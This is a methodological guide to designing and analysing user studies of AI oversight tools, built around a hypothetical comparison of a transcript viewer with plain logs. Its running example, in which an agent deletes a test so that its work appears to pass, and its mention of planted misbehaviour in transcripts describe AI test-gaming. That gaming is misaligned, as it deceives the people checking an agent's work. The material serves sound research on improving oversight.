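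In a second experiment, one video had a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. One of 50 students preferred the worse video when the interviewer claimed neither player, and ten of 50 did when she claimed the player showing it. Most students still chose the better video, which suggests that demand matters most when two tools are hard to tell apart. But among drivers who met the foreign interviewer, 27 of 50 preferred the worse video, compared with four of 50 when nobody claimed it.

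Participants seemed to believe what they said. One student who had watched two identical clips praised the interviewer's player for its better frame rate. A detailed, confident comment about a tool is therefore weak evidence that the participant saw a real difference.

Dell and colleagues attribute the bias to demand, but their script doesn't fully separate demand from novelty because the interviewer described the player as both hers and new.

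### Believing that an AI is helping

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would help them solve word puzzles by reading their stress from a webcam and adjusting the difficulty, but no such AI existed. In the main comparison, after a fake calibration round, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it.

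Participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the supposed AI and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still rated their performance higher with it. But they solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it. The published test result implies a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 6 percentage points for the difference, so a placebo effect of a few points is still possible. Perceived workload (Raw TLX) was slightly higher with the supposed AI (72 against 67, p = 0.07), so a placebo effect doesn't necessarily improve every rating.

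People who expected a larger benefit also tended to perform better with the supposed AI (correlation 0.28). This doesn't prove that their expectations helped them, because someone who struggled with the first set of puzzles but was improving might both expect to do better on the second set and do so.

Other experiments did find effects on performance. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes one. Robin Welsch, who worked on both studies, concludes there that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) led people to believe they were testing a research-based keyboard. The belief improved their typing performance as well as their ratings. Researchers therefore can't assume that participants' expectations don't affect objective measures.

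Believing that a tool works could also make people worse at oversight. In an experiment described in LMU's *Use of AI*, people took more risks when they believed they were benefiting from AI. An engineer who trusts the viewer to flag anything important might not read the tool calls and so miss a deleted test.

### When people know the hypothesis and it makes no difference

The strongest evidence against large demand effects comes from *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a random subset of their 2,254 Prolific participants what they expected to find. The three preregistered experiments used a dictator game, in which a person decides how to divide money with someone else, a moral dilemma, and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. The information changed what participants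 believed about the hypothesis, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

However, results vary widely across studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses slightly towards the hypothesis (g = 0.21, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.31). The true effect in a similar new study would probably fall between −0.46 and 0.89 (the prediction interval). Because this range includes negative values, demand can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

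With the spread of scores in the viewer study, an effect of 0.21 would be 2.6 points, and the prediction interval would run from about −6 to 11 points. The upper end is larger than the viewer's 10-point gain, so the team can't assume that demand is harmless, although accuracy may well respond to it less than the outcomes in those studies did.

### Colleagues in person and strangers online

Part of the disagreement may come from the setting. Woodley and colleagues gave online participants a hypothesis from researchers they would probably never meet. The participants in Bangalore sat face to face with someone who claimed to have made one of the players. The two studies also measured different things, so comparing them can't show how much the setting matters.

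An engineer who tests a colleague's safety tool is in some ways closer to the people in Bangalore. The engineer knows who made the tool, will see that person again, and may think the project is important or depend on the same funding. But some engineers enjoy finding fault with their colleagues' software, which would bias the results against the tool.

Politeness biases accuracy less than it biases stated preferences, because wanting to please a colleague doesn't help an engineer spot a deleted test. But engineers can easily read the plain logs less carefully, which would make the viewer look better. They might also flag more transcripts in the viewer because they assume that a good tool finds more problems, which is another reason to report d′.

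### Names, instructions and the comparison tool

The easiest way to reduce the effect of participants' expectations is to give the tools neutral names. The team can call them Layout A and Layout B and swap the letters for half the engineers. Engineers who read plain logs every day will still know which tool is new.

The instructions can also conceal the hypothesis without being false. Zizzo (2009) calls this non-deceptive obfuscation, and argues that demand effects are usually a problem only when they push results in the direction the researchers predict. The viewer team could truthfully say that it is studying how people review agent transcripts. Engineers would still need to know what they were agreeing to do, and the team should explain the full purpose afterwards.

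A comparison tool that looks unfinished shows participants which version the researchers favour. The team could give the logs the same fonts, colours and search box as the viewer, and leave out only the summaries. That takes developer time and changes what the study measures. Comparing the viewer with polished logs shows whether the summaries help, while comparing it with ordinary logs shows whether engineers would do better if they switched from what they use now. If the viewer beat ordinary logs by 10 points and polished logs by only 2, most of the gain would probably come from the formatting and search, which take less work to build.

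Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers dissociate themselves from any particular design. The viewer team could ask someone from another organisation to run the sessions from a script, without saying who built either tool. An outsider costs money and may not know what to do when the software fails. Letting a computer give all the instructions is cheaper, but Iarygina and colleagues conclude that demand effects are a problem even in fully automated experiments.

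### A sham feature

In medicine, researchers compare a new drug with a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Kosch and colleagues recommend that software studies do the equivalent by having participants compare the new system with one that only appears to have the new function. They found 27 relevant publications in a search of a major computing library, and only four had used this kind of control.

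The viewer team could add a third, sham version that shows the plain logs in random order, beside a panel with the false message that an AI has reordered the transcripts to make problems easier to find. Suppose engineers average 60% with the plain logs, 63% with the sham and 70% with the viewer. The 3-point difference between the sham and the plain logs estimates the effect of expecting help, and the 7-point difference between the viewer and the sham estimates what the viewer adds.

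With twelve engineers, neither estimate would be precise. If the spread of differences stayed the same, the interval for the 7-point difference would run from −2.5 to 16.5. The spread would probably increase, because each engineer would judge only about 13 transcripts with each version.

The sham must also be believable and harmless. If the viewer highlights suspicious steps, a sham that highlights random steps could draw attention away from the evidence, and participants might then do better with the viewer only because the sham made them worse. Shams also require deception, which usually requires ethical review and an explanation afterwards. Safety engineers may work out which tool is the sham, and colleagues who feel deceived may not volunteer again. A sham is more practical in a larger study with stand-ins for the engineers, although their expectations may differ from those of engineers.

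### Asking what participants expect

At the end of the session, the team can ask each engineer what the study was meant to show. This takes a minute, but the answers are hard to interpret. Nearly everyone will probably guess that the team hoped engineers would do better with the viewer, which leaves no unaware group for comparison. An engineer who did well with the viewer may also have inferred the hypothesis from that. Woodley and colleagues' results show that people can know a hypothesis without acting on it, so a correct guess doesn't prove the data are biased.

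Asking about expectations beforehand is more useful. After a short demonstration of each tool, engineers could predict how many of 20 transcripts they will judge correctly with it. If they expect the same score with both tools, a gain is less likely to be a placebo effect. If they expect to do much better with the viewer, the team should be more cautious about the ratings. The drawback is that asking the question suggests to engineers that the researchers expect a difference.

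### Deliberately varying demand

Researchers can also create demand on purpose and measure its effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) encourage some participants to respond in one direction and others in the opposite direction. If even obvious pressure barely changes the results, the subtler cues in an ordinary study probably matter little. Otherwise, the results under the two kinds of pressure give a range for the true effect. Across 11 standard tasks, this range averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

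Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tried to use this pressure to produce wrong conclusions. They told participants that they would do the researchers "a favor" by choosing a higher or lower value than they normally would. One task compared the price at which people would sell a lottery ticket with the price they would pay for it. Even with opposite pressure on the two sides of each comparison, the researchers could not eliminate or reverse the effects they expected from earlier research. But when the expected difference was zero, the pressure created false positives in the larger online samples.

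That exception matters for a tool that may have no effect. On the viewer's scale, a demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations is about 1.6 points, which would account for only a small part of a 10-point gain. But in the imagined study of 1,200 engineers, the gain was 0.9 points, and demand could easily have produced all of it. Controls for demand are therefore even more important in large studies that look for small effects.

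Twelve engineers are too few to use the method. If the team told six that it expected the viewer to work better and the other six that it expected the logs to work better, the difference between the two groups' gains would have a standard error of about 8.6 points, and the 95% interval would extend about 19 points on either side of the estimate. Winichakul and colleagues had nearly 80 undergraduates in each group.

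In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects and that deliberate variation works well when doubts remain. But the review covers economic experiments, where participants make decisions about money and are not usually judging a colleague's invention, so its conclusions may not fully apply to user studies of alignment tools.

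### Equal practice

People are often slower with a new tool at first, even if it is better in the long run. Users of OPTI, a keyboard layout designed for faster typing, needed about four hours of practice to match their speed on an ordinary keyboard, so a one-hour test would have made OPTI look slower.

A study can also give the new tool an unfair advantage. If engineers get a 20-minute tutorial on the viewer and none on the logs, they may learn from it what misbehaviour looks like. Both tools should have tutorials of the same length, with the same examples and advice about what to look for.

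Equal practice time doesn't make up for years of experience with logs. The team could instead have everyone practise with each tool until they can do basic operations, such as finding a given tool call within 30 seconds. This takes longer and gives slower learners more practice, and the paper should report that difference. The right amount of practice depends on the claim. A team testing how well the viewer works for new users should give only the introduction that new users would get.

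### Repeated use over weeks

To find out how experienced users perform, researchers generally have to train people. *The Influence of Eye Gaze Interaction Technique Expertise and the Guided Evaluation* (Mutasim, Batmaz and colleagues, 2025) describes training over several days as the most reliable and valid way to estimate how fast experienced users can type. Longer use also gives novelty time to fade. In earlier studies reviewed by Ma and colleagues, engagement with technologies such as activity trackers, virtual reality and large public displays often rose sharply at first and then declined.

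The viewer team could let the engineers use the viewer at work for six weeks and test them in the first and last weeks. Each test needs new transcripts and both tools, because the engineers may also get better at reading logs. If the viewer's advantage shrinks, novelty may have contributed to the early result. If it grows, lack of practice probably reduced the early advantage. These two effects can cancel out, so a stable advantage doesn't rule out either.

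With ten transcripts per tool in each test, chance variation in the answers alone would give the change in the viewer's advantage a standard error of about 9 points, so the study could easily miss a fall from 10 points to 5. Records of voluntary use would be more informative. If eleven engineers open the viewer every day in the first week and only three still do in the sixth, then probably either novelty explained much of its early popularity or the engineers found problems they hadn't noticed in the first session.

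In a long study, engineers who dislike the viewer may drop out, which biases the results in its favor. If the developers fix faults halfway through, the first and last tests will measure different versions of the tool. New target models may also arrive during the six weeks and change what engineers need to look for.

### A realistic plan for twelve engineers

The team doesn't have time for every remedy. The 40 transcripts take each engineer 200 minutes. Five practice transcripts with each tool would add 50 minutes, and questions about expectations would add roughly ten more, for a total of 4 hours 20 minutes. That is too long for one sitting, so each engineer should come on two days and use one tool each day.

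Limited money is probably best spent on an outside experimenter and a polished set of logs, because many of the other precautions cost little. Neutral names and a script take an afternoon to prepare. The team can skip the sham and not deliberately vary demand, since twelve people are too few to estimate either effect usefully. If the first results look promising, following a few engineers for several weeks would be more informative than adding another questionnaire to the first session.

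### What published papers leave out

Readers often can't tell whether researchers took any of these precautions. Klein and co-authors examined the method sections of experiments in two psychology journals and found that they usually gave little or no information about what might shape experimenters' expectations or create demand effects. A paper on a tool study should state who ran the sessions, what names participants saw for the tools, and how much training they had with each. It should also include the full instructions, because even a phrase as short as "our new viewer" can influence participants' answers.

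Readers should be suspicious if ratings and preference strongly favour the new tool but performance barely changes, because such results resemble what Ma and colleagues found with identical products. The tool may still be more pleasant to use, but showing this requires better evidence than first impressions. The claim would be more convincing if the study gave the tool a neutral name and measured participants' responses again after a few weeks.

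## Designing and analysing comparisons across people, tasks and models

A user study of an alignment tool covers a few people and a few tasks, usually with output from one or two target models, but researchers nearly always want to draw conclusions about other people, tasks and models. Whether the study supports those conclusions depends on who uses which tool in what order, and on which sources of variation the analysis accounts for.

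### When each person should use both tools

The twelve engineers in the viewer study each used both tools, which gave about the same precision as 34 engineers using one tool each. The size of this saving depends on the correlation r between people's scores with the two tools. If the scores are similarly spread out, a between-subjects study needs more people by a factor of:

2 / (1 − r)

The factor is 2.9 at the viewer study's correlation of about 0.3, and it would be ten at a correlation of 0.8. Even with no correlation it would be two, because each person supplies only one score.

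People also change during a session, as they get more practised or more tired. Counterbalancing means varying the order of the tools so that these changes don't favour either one. Engineers shouldn't read the same transcript twice, so the team also has to vary which set of transcripts goes with which tool. That makes four groups, with three engineers assigned to each at random:

| Group | First | Second |
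|---|---|---|
| 1 | Viewer, set A | Logs, set B |
| 2 | Viewer, set B | Logs, set A |
| 3 | Logs, set A | Viewer, set B |
| 4 | Logs, set B | Viewer, set A |

Three tools have six possible orders, so two engineers could follow each order. For more tools, researchers often use a Latin square, a set of orders in which every tool appears once in every position.

### When the first tool changes how people use the second

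Carryover is any effect of the first tool on performance with the second. Counterbalancing cancels it only if it is equally strong in both orders. In the table, the viewer's true gain is always 10 points.

| Situation | Order | Logs | Viewer | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice adds 4 points to the second tool | Viewer first | 64% | 70% | 6 |
| | Logs first | 60% | 74% | 14 |
| The viewer teaches people what to look for | Viewer first | 68% | 70% | 2 |
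| | Logs first | 60% | 70% | 10 |

Ordinary practice doesn't bias the estimate, because the gains from the two orders average to 10 points. But if engineers learn from the viewer's summaries to check for deleted tests, they will also do better when they use the logs afterwards, and the average gain will fall to 6 points. The team could compare only the first tool each engineer used, which gives the right answer on average but raises the standard error from 4.3 to 7.3 points.

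Twelve engineers are too few to detect carryover reliably, so the team has to judge the risk before the study. If the first tool reveals something people can't forget, such as the hidden behaviour in an auditing game, a between-subjects design is the only safe choice. A week's break doesn't help, and a second game with a different hidden behaviour helps only partly, because people also learn how to search.

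Researchers can at least report results separately for each order of conditions. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared TaskVM, an interface for supervising agents that operate ordinary software, with a chat interface. Each of the 37 participants used both. Workload was 11.5 points lower with TaskVM for people who used it first and 6.9 points lower for those who used it second. It is reassuring that both orders favoured TaskVM, but carryover could still have shifted the average difference.

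A fixed task order can prevent one kind of carryover but make it harder to compare the tasks themselves. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) varied which interface the 20 participants used first, a chatbot or a dashboard, but always gave them easy tasks before hard ones so that the hard tasks wouldn't make the easy ones seem trivial. The fixed task order doesn't bias the comparison of interfaces, but any difference between easy and hard tasks also includes the effects of practice and fatigue.

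### Many judgements from few people

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, imagine a pet-food maker who measures how much cats eat of two recipes over 28 days. The evidence for the more popular recipe would look moderately good to a reader who didn't know that only seven cats took part. Measuring one cat at four meals gives more information about that cat, but much less about other cats than measuring four cats at one meal each.

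The same applies to the 240 judgements that twelve engineers make with the viewer. For estimating the average score with one tool, n people who each make k judgements provide as much information as this many independent judgements:

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the 240 judgements give about as much information as 83 independent ones. If ρ is 1, so that each engineer is always right or always wrong, they give only as much as 12.

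The paired t-test avoids the problem by reducing each engineer's 40 judgements to one difference. The twelve differences are independent across engineers, but the engineers all read the same 40 transcripts.

### Tasks and target models are samples too

Other transcripts might have produced a different gain. If the viewer displays deleted tests well, a set of transcripts with many deleted tests will exaggerate the gain, and recruiting more engineers won't correct that. Clark made this argument in 1973 about language experiments, in which researchers treated the people as a sample but ignored that the words were a sample too.

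The error can be large. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments in which every item appeared in both conditions, as the transcripts do here. A test that treated only people as a sample gave false positives 14% to 18% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. According to Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the rate can be at least ten times the intended one in extreme cases.

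Target models cause the same problem, and studies usually have far fewer of them. If every engineer works with every model, the standard error of the average gain is roughly:

standard error = √(s_p²/n + s_m²/m)

The study has n people and m target models. The viewer's gain varies between people with standard deviation s_p and between models with standard deviation s_m. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) adds a third term for chance in individual judgements. The table shows the versions with and without this term, with s_p and s_m both set to 10 points and each engineer making 20 judgements with each tool.

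| Engineers | Target models | Standard error (points) | With chance in judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 24 | 2 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Doubling the number of models reduces the standard error considerably, but doubling the number of engineers hardly changes it. With only two models, no number of engineers can bring it below 7.1 points. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) showed in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that this kind of limit can keep a study's power low however many people take part.

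Using four models instead of two needn't take more of the engineers' time, because each engineer can read ten transcripts from each model instead of 20. The extra work is in generating the transcripts, planting misbehaviour and checking the labels. The team could also give different groups of engineers different transcripts, which Judd and colleagues recommend when each response is a burden. If three groups of four engineers each read a different set of 40 transcripts, the study would cover 120 without anyone reading more.

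Extra models help less if the gain is similar on all of them. If s_m were 2 points instead of 10, the simpler formula would give 3.2 points for twelve engineers and two models, 2.5 with twice as many engineers, and 3.1 with twice as many models. Nobody knows s_m for the viewer, but target models can differ widely, as they did in *AuditBench*. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), predicted attack success rates varied more across the five target models than with the template and subject of the instructions combined.

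The formula also assumes that the models are a random sample of the ones the claim is about. In practice, researchers use whichever models they can get. Choosing models from several developers helps, but next year's models may still differ from all of them.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates the average effect of a tool while allowing for differences between people and between tasks. (It is a statistical model, unrelated to the target model.) For the viewer study, it could be:

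log-odds of a correct judgement = b₀ + b₁V + (e₀ + e₁V) + (t₀ + t₁V)

V is 1 for the viewer and 0 for the logs. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Using them keeps every predicted percentage between 0 and 100.

- b₀ is the average result with the logs, and b₁ is the viewer's average effect, which is what the team wants to know. A rise from 60% to 70% corresponds to a b₁ of about 0.44.
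- e₀ is how much better or worse than average an engineer is with the logs, and e₁ is how much more or less than average that engineer gains from the viewer.
- t₀ and t₁ are the same two quantities for a transcript.

Statisticians call b₀ and b₁ fixed effects and the others random effects. The terms e₀ and t₀ are random intercepts, and e₁ and t₁ are random slopes. In the notation of R, a widely used statistics program, the model is:

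`correct ~ viewer + (1 + viewer | engineer) + (1 + viewer | transcript)`

With enough target models, the team would add `(1 + viewer | model)`.

The random slopes are easy to leave out, but doing so is a serious mistake. Without them, the model assumes that the viewer helps every engineer equally on every transcript. If some engineers gain and others lose, a sample that happens to include a few more of those who gain will look like strong evidence for the viewer. In simulations by Barr and colleagues where people and items appeared in both conditions, models with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for models with the slopes. These simulations used continuous outcomes such as reaction times, and models of right-or-wrong answers are harder to fit.

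A random slope is necessary only for something that appears in more than one condition. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants made 7,455 judgements about whether texts came from a person or an AI. Each participant saw explanations from only one method, so a random intercept for each participant was enough for comparing the methods. But the 678 texts appeared with every method, so by Barr and colleagues' rule the statistical model should have included both random intercepts and random slopes for them, and it included only the intercepts.

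That model also let each method's effect differ between human and AI texts, because a pilot had suggested that some explanations made people more likely to answer "human". The viewer team should similarly let the viewer's effect differ between flawed and innocent transcripts. Otherwise, they can't tell from the model whether the viewer raises hits and false alarms together.

No mixed-effects model makes up for a bad design. The standard versions assume that there is no carryover, for example.

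### When the sample is too small for the full model

With twelve engineers, the software may fail to find a solution, or it may estimate one of the variances as exactly zero, which statisticians call a singular fit. The viewer study could easily produce a singular fit, because luck alone in 20 right-or-wrong judgements with each tool would give the engineers' differences a standard deviation of about 15 points, as large as the one observed. The study can't distinguish real differences in gain from luck, so a variance estimate of zero wouldn't show that every engineer gains equally from the viewer.

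The team should simplify other parts of the model before dropping the random slopes. Barr and colleagues found that removing the correlation between intercepts and slopes did little harm. In the viewer study, the model would then no longer estimate whether engineers who are good with the logs gain less from the viewer.

Target models need a different approach, because a standard deviation calculated from two or three of them is little better than a guess. A common rule is that a random effect needs at least five groups. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) found that fewer can be acceptable if the variation between groups isn't itself of interest, but its simulations included no random slopes. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) simulated random slopes with two to eight groups, and recommended starting with a mixed-effects model and switching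 to fixed effects if the fit is singular.

Treating target models as fixed effects means estimating the viewer's gain separately for each model and limiting the claim to the models tested. With two models, this is usually sensible. If the viewer adds 16 points on one model and 4 on the other, readers learn more from those two numbers than from their average of 10.

If even a simplified model fails, the team can calculate one difference per engineer and run a paired test. It can also do this per transcript, since six engineers read each one in the viewer and six read it in the logs. Requiring both tests to be significant still gives too many false positives when the gain varies a lot between engineers and transcripts, but Barr and colleagues consider this approach acceptable when the full model isn't possible.

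### Eight people and 256 patterns

The AgentGUI study was carefully designed, but careful design can't fix every problem with a small study. Zhao and colleagues recorded two runs of an agent on each of two research tasks, so that no result would depend on one unusual run. Each of the eight participants answered questions about a run of one task in AgentGUI and a run of the other task in the older dashboard. Four participants used AgentGUI first, and each run had two readers in each interface.

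Using different tasks meant that nobody could remember answers from the first interface. But each person's difference between interfaces also includes the difference between the tasks. If questions about one task take 40 seconds longer, half of the participants will appear to save 40 seconds too much and the other half 40 seconds too little. The average is still right, but the spread is larger. All four runs also came from the same agent and the same underlying model, so the study can't show whether the benefit extends to other agents or models.

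Participants were both faster and more accurate with AgentGUI. They answered 93% of questions correctly with it, compared with 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). Part of that gap comes from one person who scored 50% with the dashboard, where the other seven averaged about 84%.

The p-values come from an exact sign-flip test. If the interface had no effect, each participant's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight differences have 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of those patterns that give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. For time, that was six patterns out of 256, or 0.023.

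If all eight people are faster with AgentGUI, two of the 256 possible patterns are this extreme: the observed one and its reverse, in which all eight are slower. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008. Zhao and colleagues report this value for questions about how the agent had spent its time, so all eight participants must have answered them faster with AgentGUI. With five participants the minimum would be 2/32, or 0.06, so no effect could be significant at the 0.05 level, however large.

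Small decisions about the data also matter more with only eight participants. The researchers dropped one 833-second response because someone had interrupted the participant. Keeping it would have raised that person's average by about 50 seconds, nearly as much as the difference between the interfaces. They also removed a question that had no correct answer and accepted extra answers to two others. These choices are reasonable and the paper lists them, but they would be more convincing if the researchers had set the rules in advance.

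### Choosing a test for scores and ratings

The sign-flip test, a kind of permutation test, uses the size of each difference but doesn't assume a normal distribution. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes with ranks, which limits the influence of one extreme person. The sign test counts only how many people did better with each tool. Applied to the twelve engineers' scores, the three tests and the ordinary t-test give:

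| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.04 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.049 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.054 |
| Sign test | 0.23 |

The first three differ very little as evidence, but one is on the opposite side of 0.05 from the other two. A researcher who tries every test and reports only the lowest p-value can turn a borderline result into a significant one. Figliè and colleagues report both results where they used two tests. For one accuracy comparison, the sign test gave p = 0.039 and the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.078.

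Ratings are ordinal, meaning that the steps between them may not be equal, so many researchers use the Wilcoxon test, as Figliè and colleagues did for workload. The Wilcoxon test doesn't fully solve the problem, because it still ranks people by how much their ratings changed. The sign test avoids this, but it discards so much information that a small study will often miss a real difference. For a single rating, a sensible compromise is to report the Wilcoxon test along with the number of people who rated each tool higher. For a score averaged over several items, a sign-flip or t-test is usually reasonable.

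### Correcting for many outcomes

A study that tests six independent outcomes at the 0.05 level has a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tool has no effect on any of them. With ten outcomes, the chance is 40%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of daily conversations with language models, uses Holm's method for three comparisons between conditions.

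The TaskVM paper reports all of its planned tests without a correction, which lets readers apply one. These are its six main questionnaire scores:

| Outcome | p-value | Holm's threshold | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.0030 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Control over recovery from errors | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with support | 0.0222 | 0.0125 | No |
| Transparency | 0.0809 | 0.0167 | No |
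| Usability | 0.0881 | 0.0250 | No |
| Workload | 0.0938 | 0.0500 | No |

The evidence survives for trust and control but not for satisfaction. Neither surviving result shows better oversight, because participants' own interventions succeeded equally often with both interfaces.

In a very small study, correcting for many outcomes can make a significant result impossible. With eight participants, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0078, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0071 for seven outcomes. The AgentGUI paper has more than seven outcomes, counting each type of question and the workload ratings. If overall time and accuracy were its only main outcomes, both would be significant after Holm's correction. A team with few participants should therefore choose one or two main outcomes before the study and describe the rest as exploratory.

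### Signs of wrongly pooled observations

The mistake of treating repeated judgements from the same person as independent is easiest to spot in the degrees of freedom, the number that usually appears in brackets after t. If twelve engineers each use both tools and make 480 judgements in total, a paired t-test has 11 degrees of freedom. If the paper reports t(478), the researchers have treated all 480 judgements as independent. Using a chi-squared test on the total numbers of right and wrong answers is the same mistake.

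Papers that use a mixed-effects model should print its full formula. Readers can't tell from "We used a mixed-effects model with random effects for participants" whether the model included random slopes or treated tasks as a sample. Judd and colleagues also warn of published analyses that ignore the variation between tasks by modelling them as if each participant had different ones, although everyone saw the same tasks.

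A results table can report large counts of answers as long as the statistical test treats each participant as the unit of analysis. In the TaskVM study, participants correctly answered 56 of 66 questions about the agent's actions when they used the new interface and 44 of 60 when they used the chat. Only eight people had answered such questions with both, so the researchers compared the two conditions using those eight, found no significant difference, and called the result directional evidence. Readers can't make that comparison themselves when a paper gives only the totals. Printing one row per participant, as in the table for the viewer study, takes little space and lets anyone check the result.

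## Sample size and inflated effects

The viewer study has twelve engineers because the team could not recruit more. Its average gain of 10 points was barely significant (p = 0.04). In a study this small, a significant result tends to overstate the true gain, even if the design and analysis are sound.

### A hundred identical studies

Suppose the viewer's true average gain is 6 points and the engineers' differences have a standard deviation of 15. The true d_z is then 6 / 15, or 0.4. Suppose also that 100 teams each run the same study with a different set of twelve engineers.

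With twelve pairs of scores, a result is significant only if the t-statistic is at least 2.20. Since d_z = t / √n, the smallest d_z that can be significant is:

2.20 / √12 = 0.64

A team that estimates d_z at exactly its true value, 0.4, will therefore report a non-significant result. Only about 24 of the 100 teams will get a significant result, and all of them will overestimate d_z or get its direction wrong. Their estimates will average about 0.86, roughly twice the true value, and their reported gains will average about 11 points instead of 6.

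If all 100 teams publish, readers can average the results and get close to 6 points. That average will be too high if teams publish only significant results, or if readers notice only those. A single study is subject to the same bias if its authors would have dropped the project, or emphasised a different outcome, after a non-significant result.

### Exaggeration and wrong signs

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The wrong-sign risk, or Type S (sign) error rate, is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The table gives both for a study of twelve engineers with a standard deviation of 15 points.

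| True gain (points) | True d_z | Power | Average significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong-sign risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 6% | 9.6 | 6.4 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10% | 10.0 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.4 | 24% | 11.1 | 1.8 | under 1% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 56% | 12.8 | 1.3 | under 1% |
| 15 | 1.0 | 88% | 15.9 | 1.1 | under 1% |

The average statistically significant estimate is almost the same whether the true gain is 1.5 points or 6. A published gain of 10 points in a study of twelve engineers is therefore weak evidence about whether the viewer is very useful or almost useless.

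According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below about 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it is below about 10%. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12.

A study with thousands of participants can still be too small to estimate a small effect reliably. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, statistically significant estimates from such a survey would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% would be in the wrong direction.

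Nobody knows the true effect, so the calculation has to assume one, and a sceptic can make any result look unreliable by assuming a tiny effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead report the smallest effect that could have been significant, or an estimate adjusted for selection. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, accepts that the two measures can be useful in teaching but thinks other statistics make the same point more coherently.

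For the viewer, the smallest significant d_z, 0.64, is easier to report than the exaggeration ratio because it requires no guess about the true effect. The observed d_z was 0.67, barely above it. The exaggeration ratio is still useful for planning if the team calculates it for several plausible effects. Dividing the observed 10 points by 1.8 would not reliably correct the estimate, because the ratio is an average across many significant studies, and any one of them may be much closer to the truth or much further from it.

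### Power calculated after the study

Some researchers calculate power after a study by treating the observed effect as the true one. This "observed power" adds no information beyond the p-value, because the p-value determines it for a given test and sample size. A result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%. The viewer study's p-value of 0.04 gives about 56%, and a study with p = 0.27 would have about 18%.

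Observed power is also misleading. If the true gain is 6 points, the study's real power is 24%, but any team with a significant result will calculate an observed power above 50%. Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, recommends disregarding such figures. Gelman and Carlin write that researchers often use low observed power to excuse a non-significant result. A confidence interval describes such a result better.

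A power calculation done after a study makes sense if the assumed effect doesn't come from the study's own results. For example, a reader could calculate the power the study had, with twelve engineers, to detect a gain of 5 points, the smallest that would justify switching tools. The answer, 18%, doesn't depend on the effect the study observed.

### Sample sizes in human-computer interaction

In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined all 465 papers from the 2014 CHI conference and found that the most common sample size was 12. The median was 18, and 70% of the studies that reported a sample size had fewer than 30 participants. In-person within-subjects experiments averaged 17 participants.

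Caine warns against treating these figures as a standard that justifies a sample size, since many people may have chosen the same unsuitable number. But she also criticises reviewers who reject a paper because its sample feels too small. There is no size at which a sample becomes valid, and each extra participant adds some information, though eventually less and less.

A two-condition, within-subjects study with 17 participants has 49% power to detect a d_z of 0.5, which researchers usually call a medium effect. Caine gives 49% as the power for a large effect, but for a d_z of 0.8, the usual benchmark for a large effect, the power would be about 87%.

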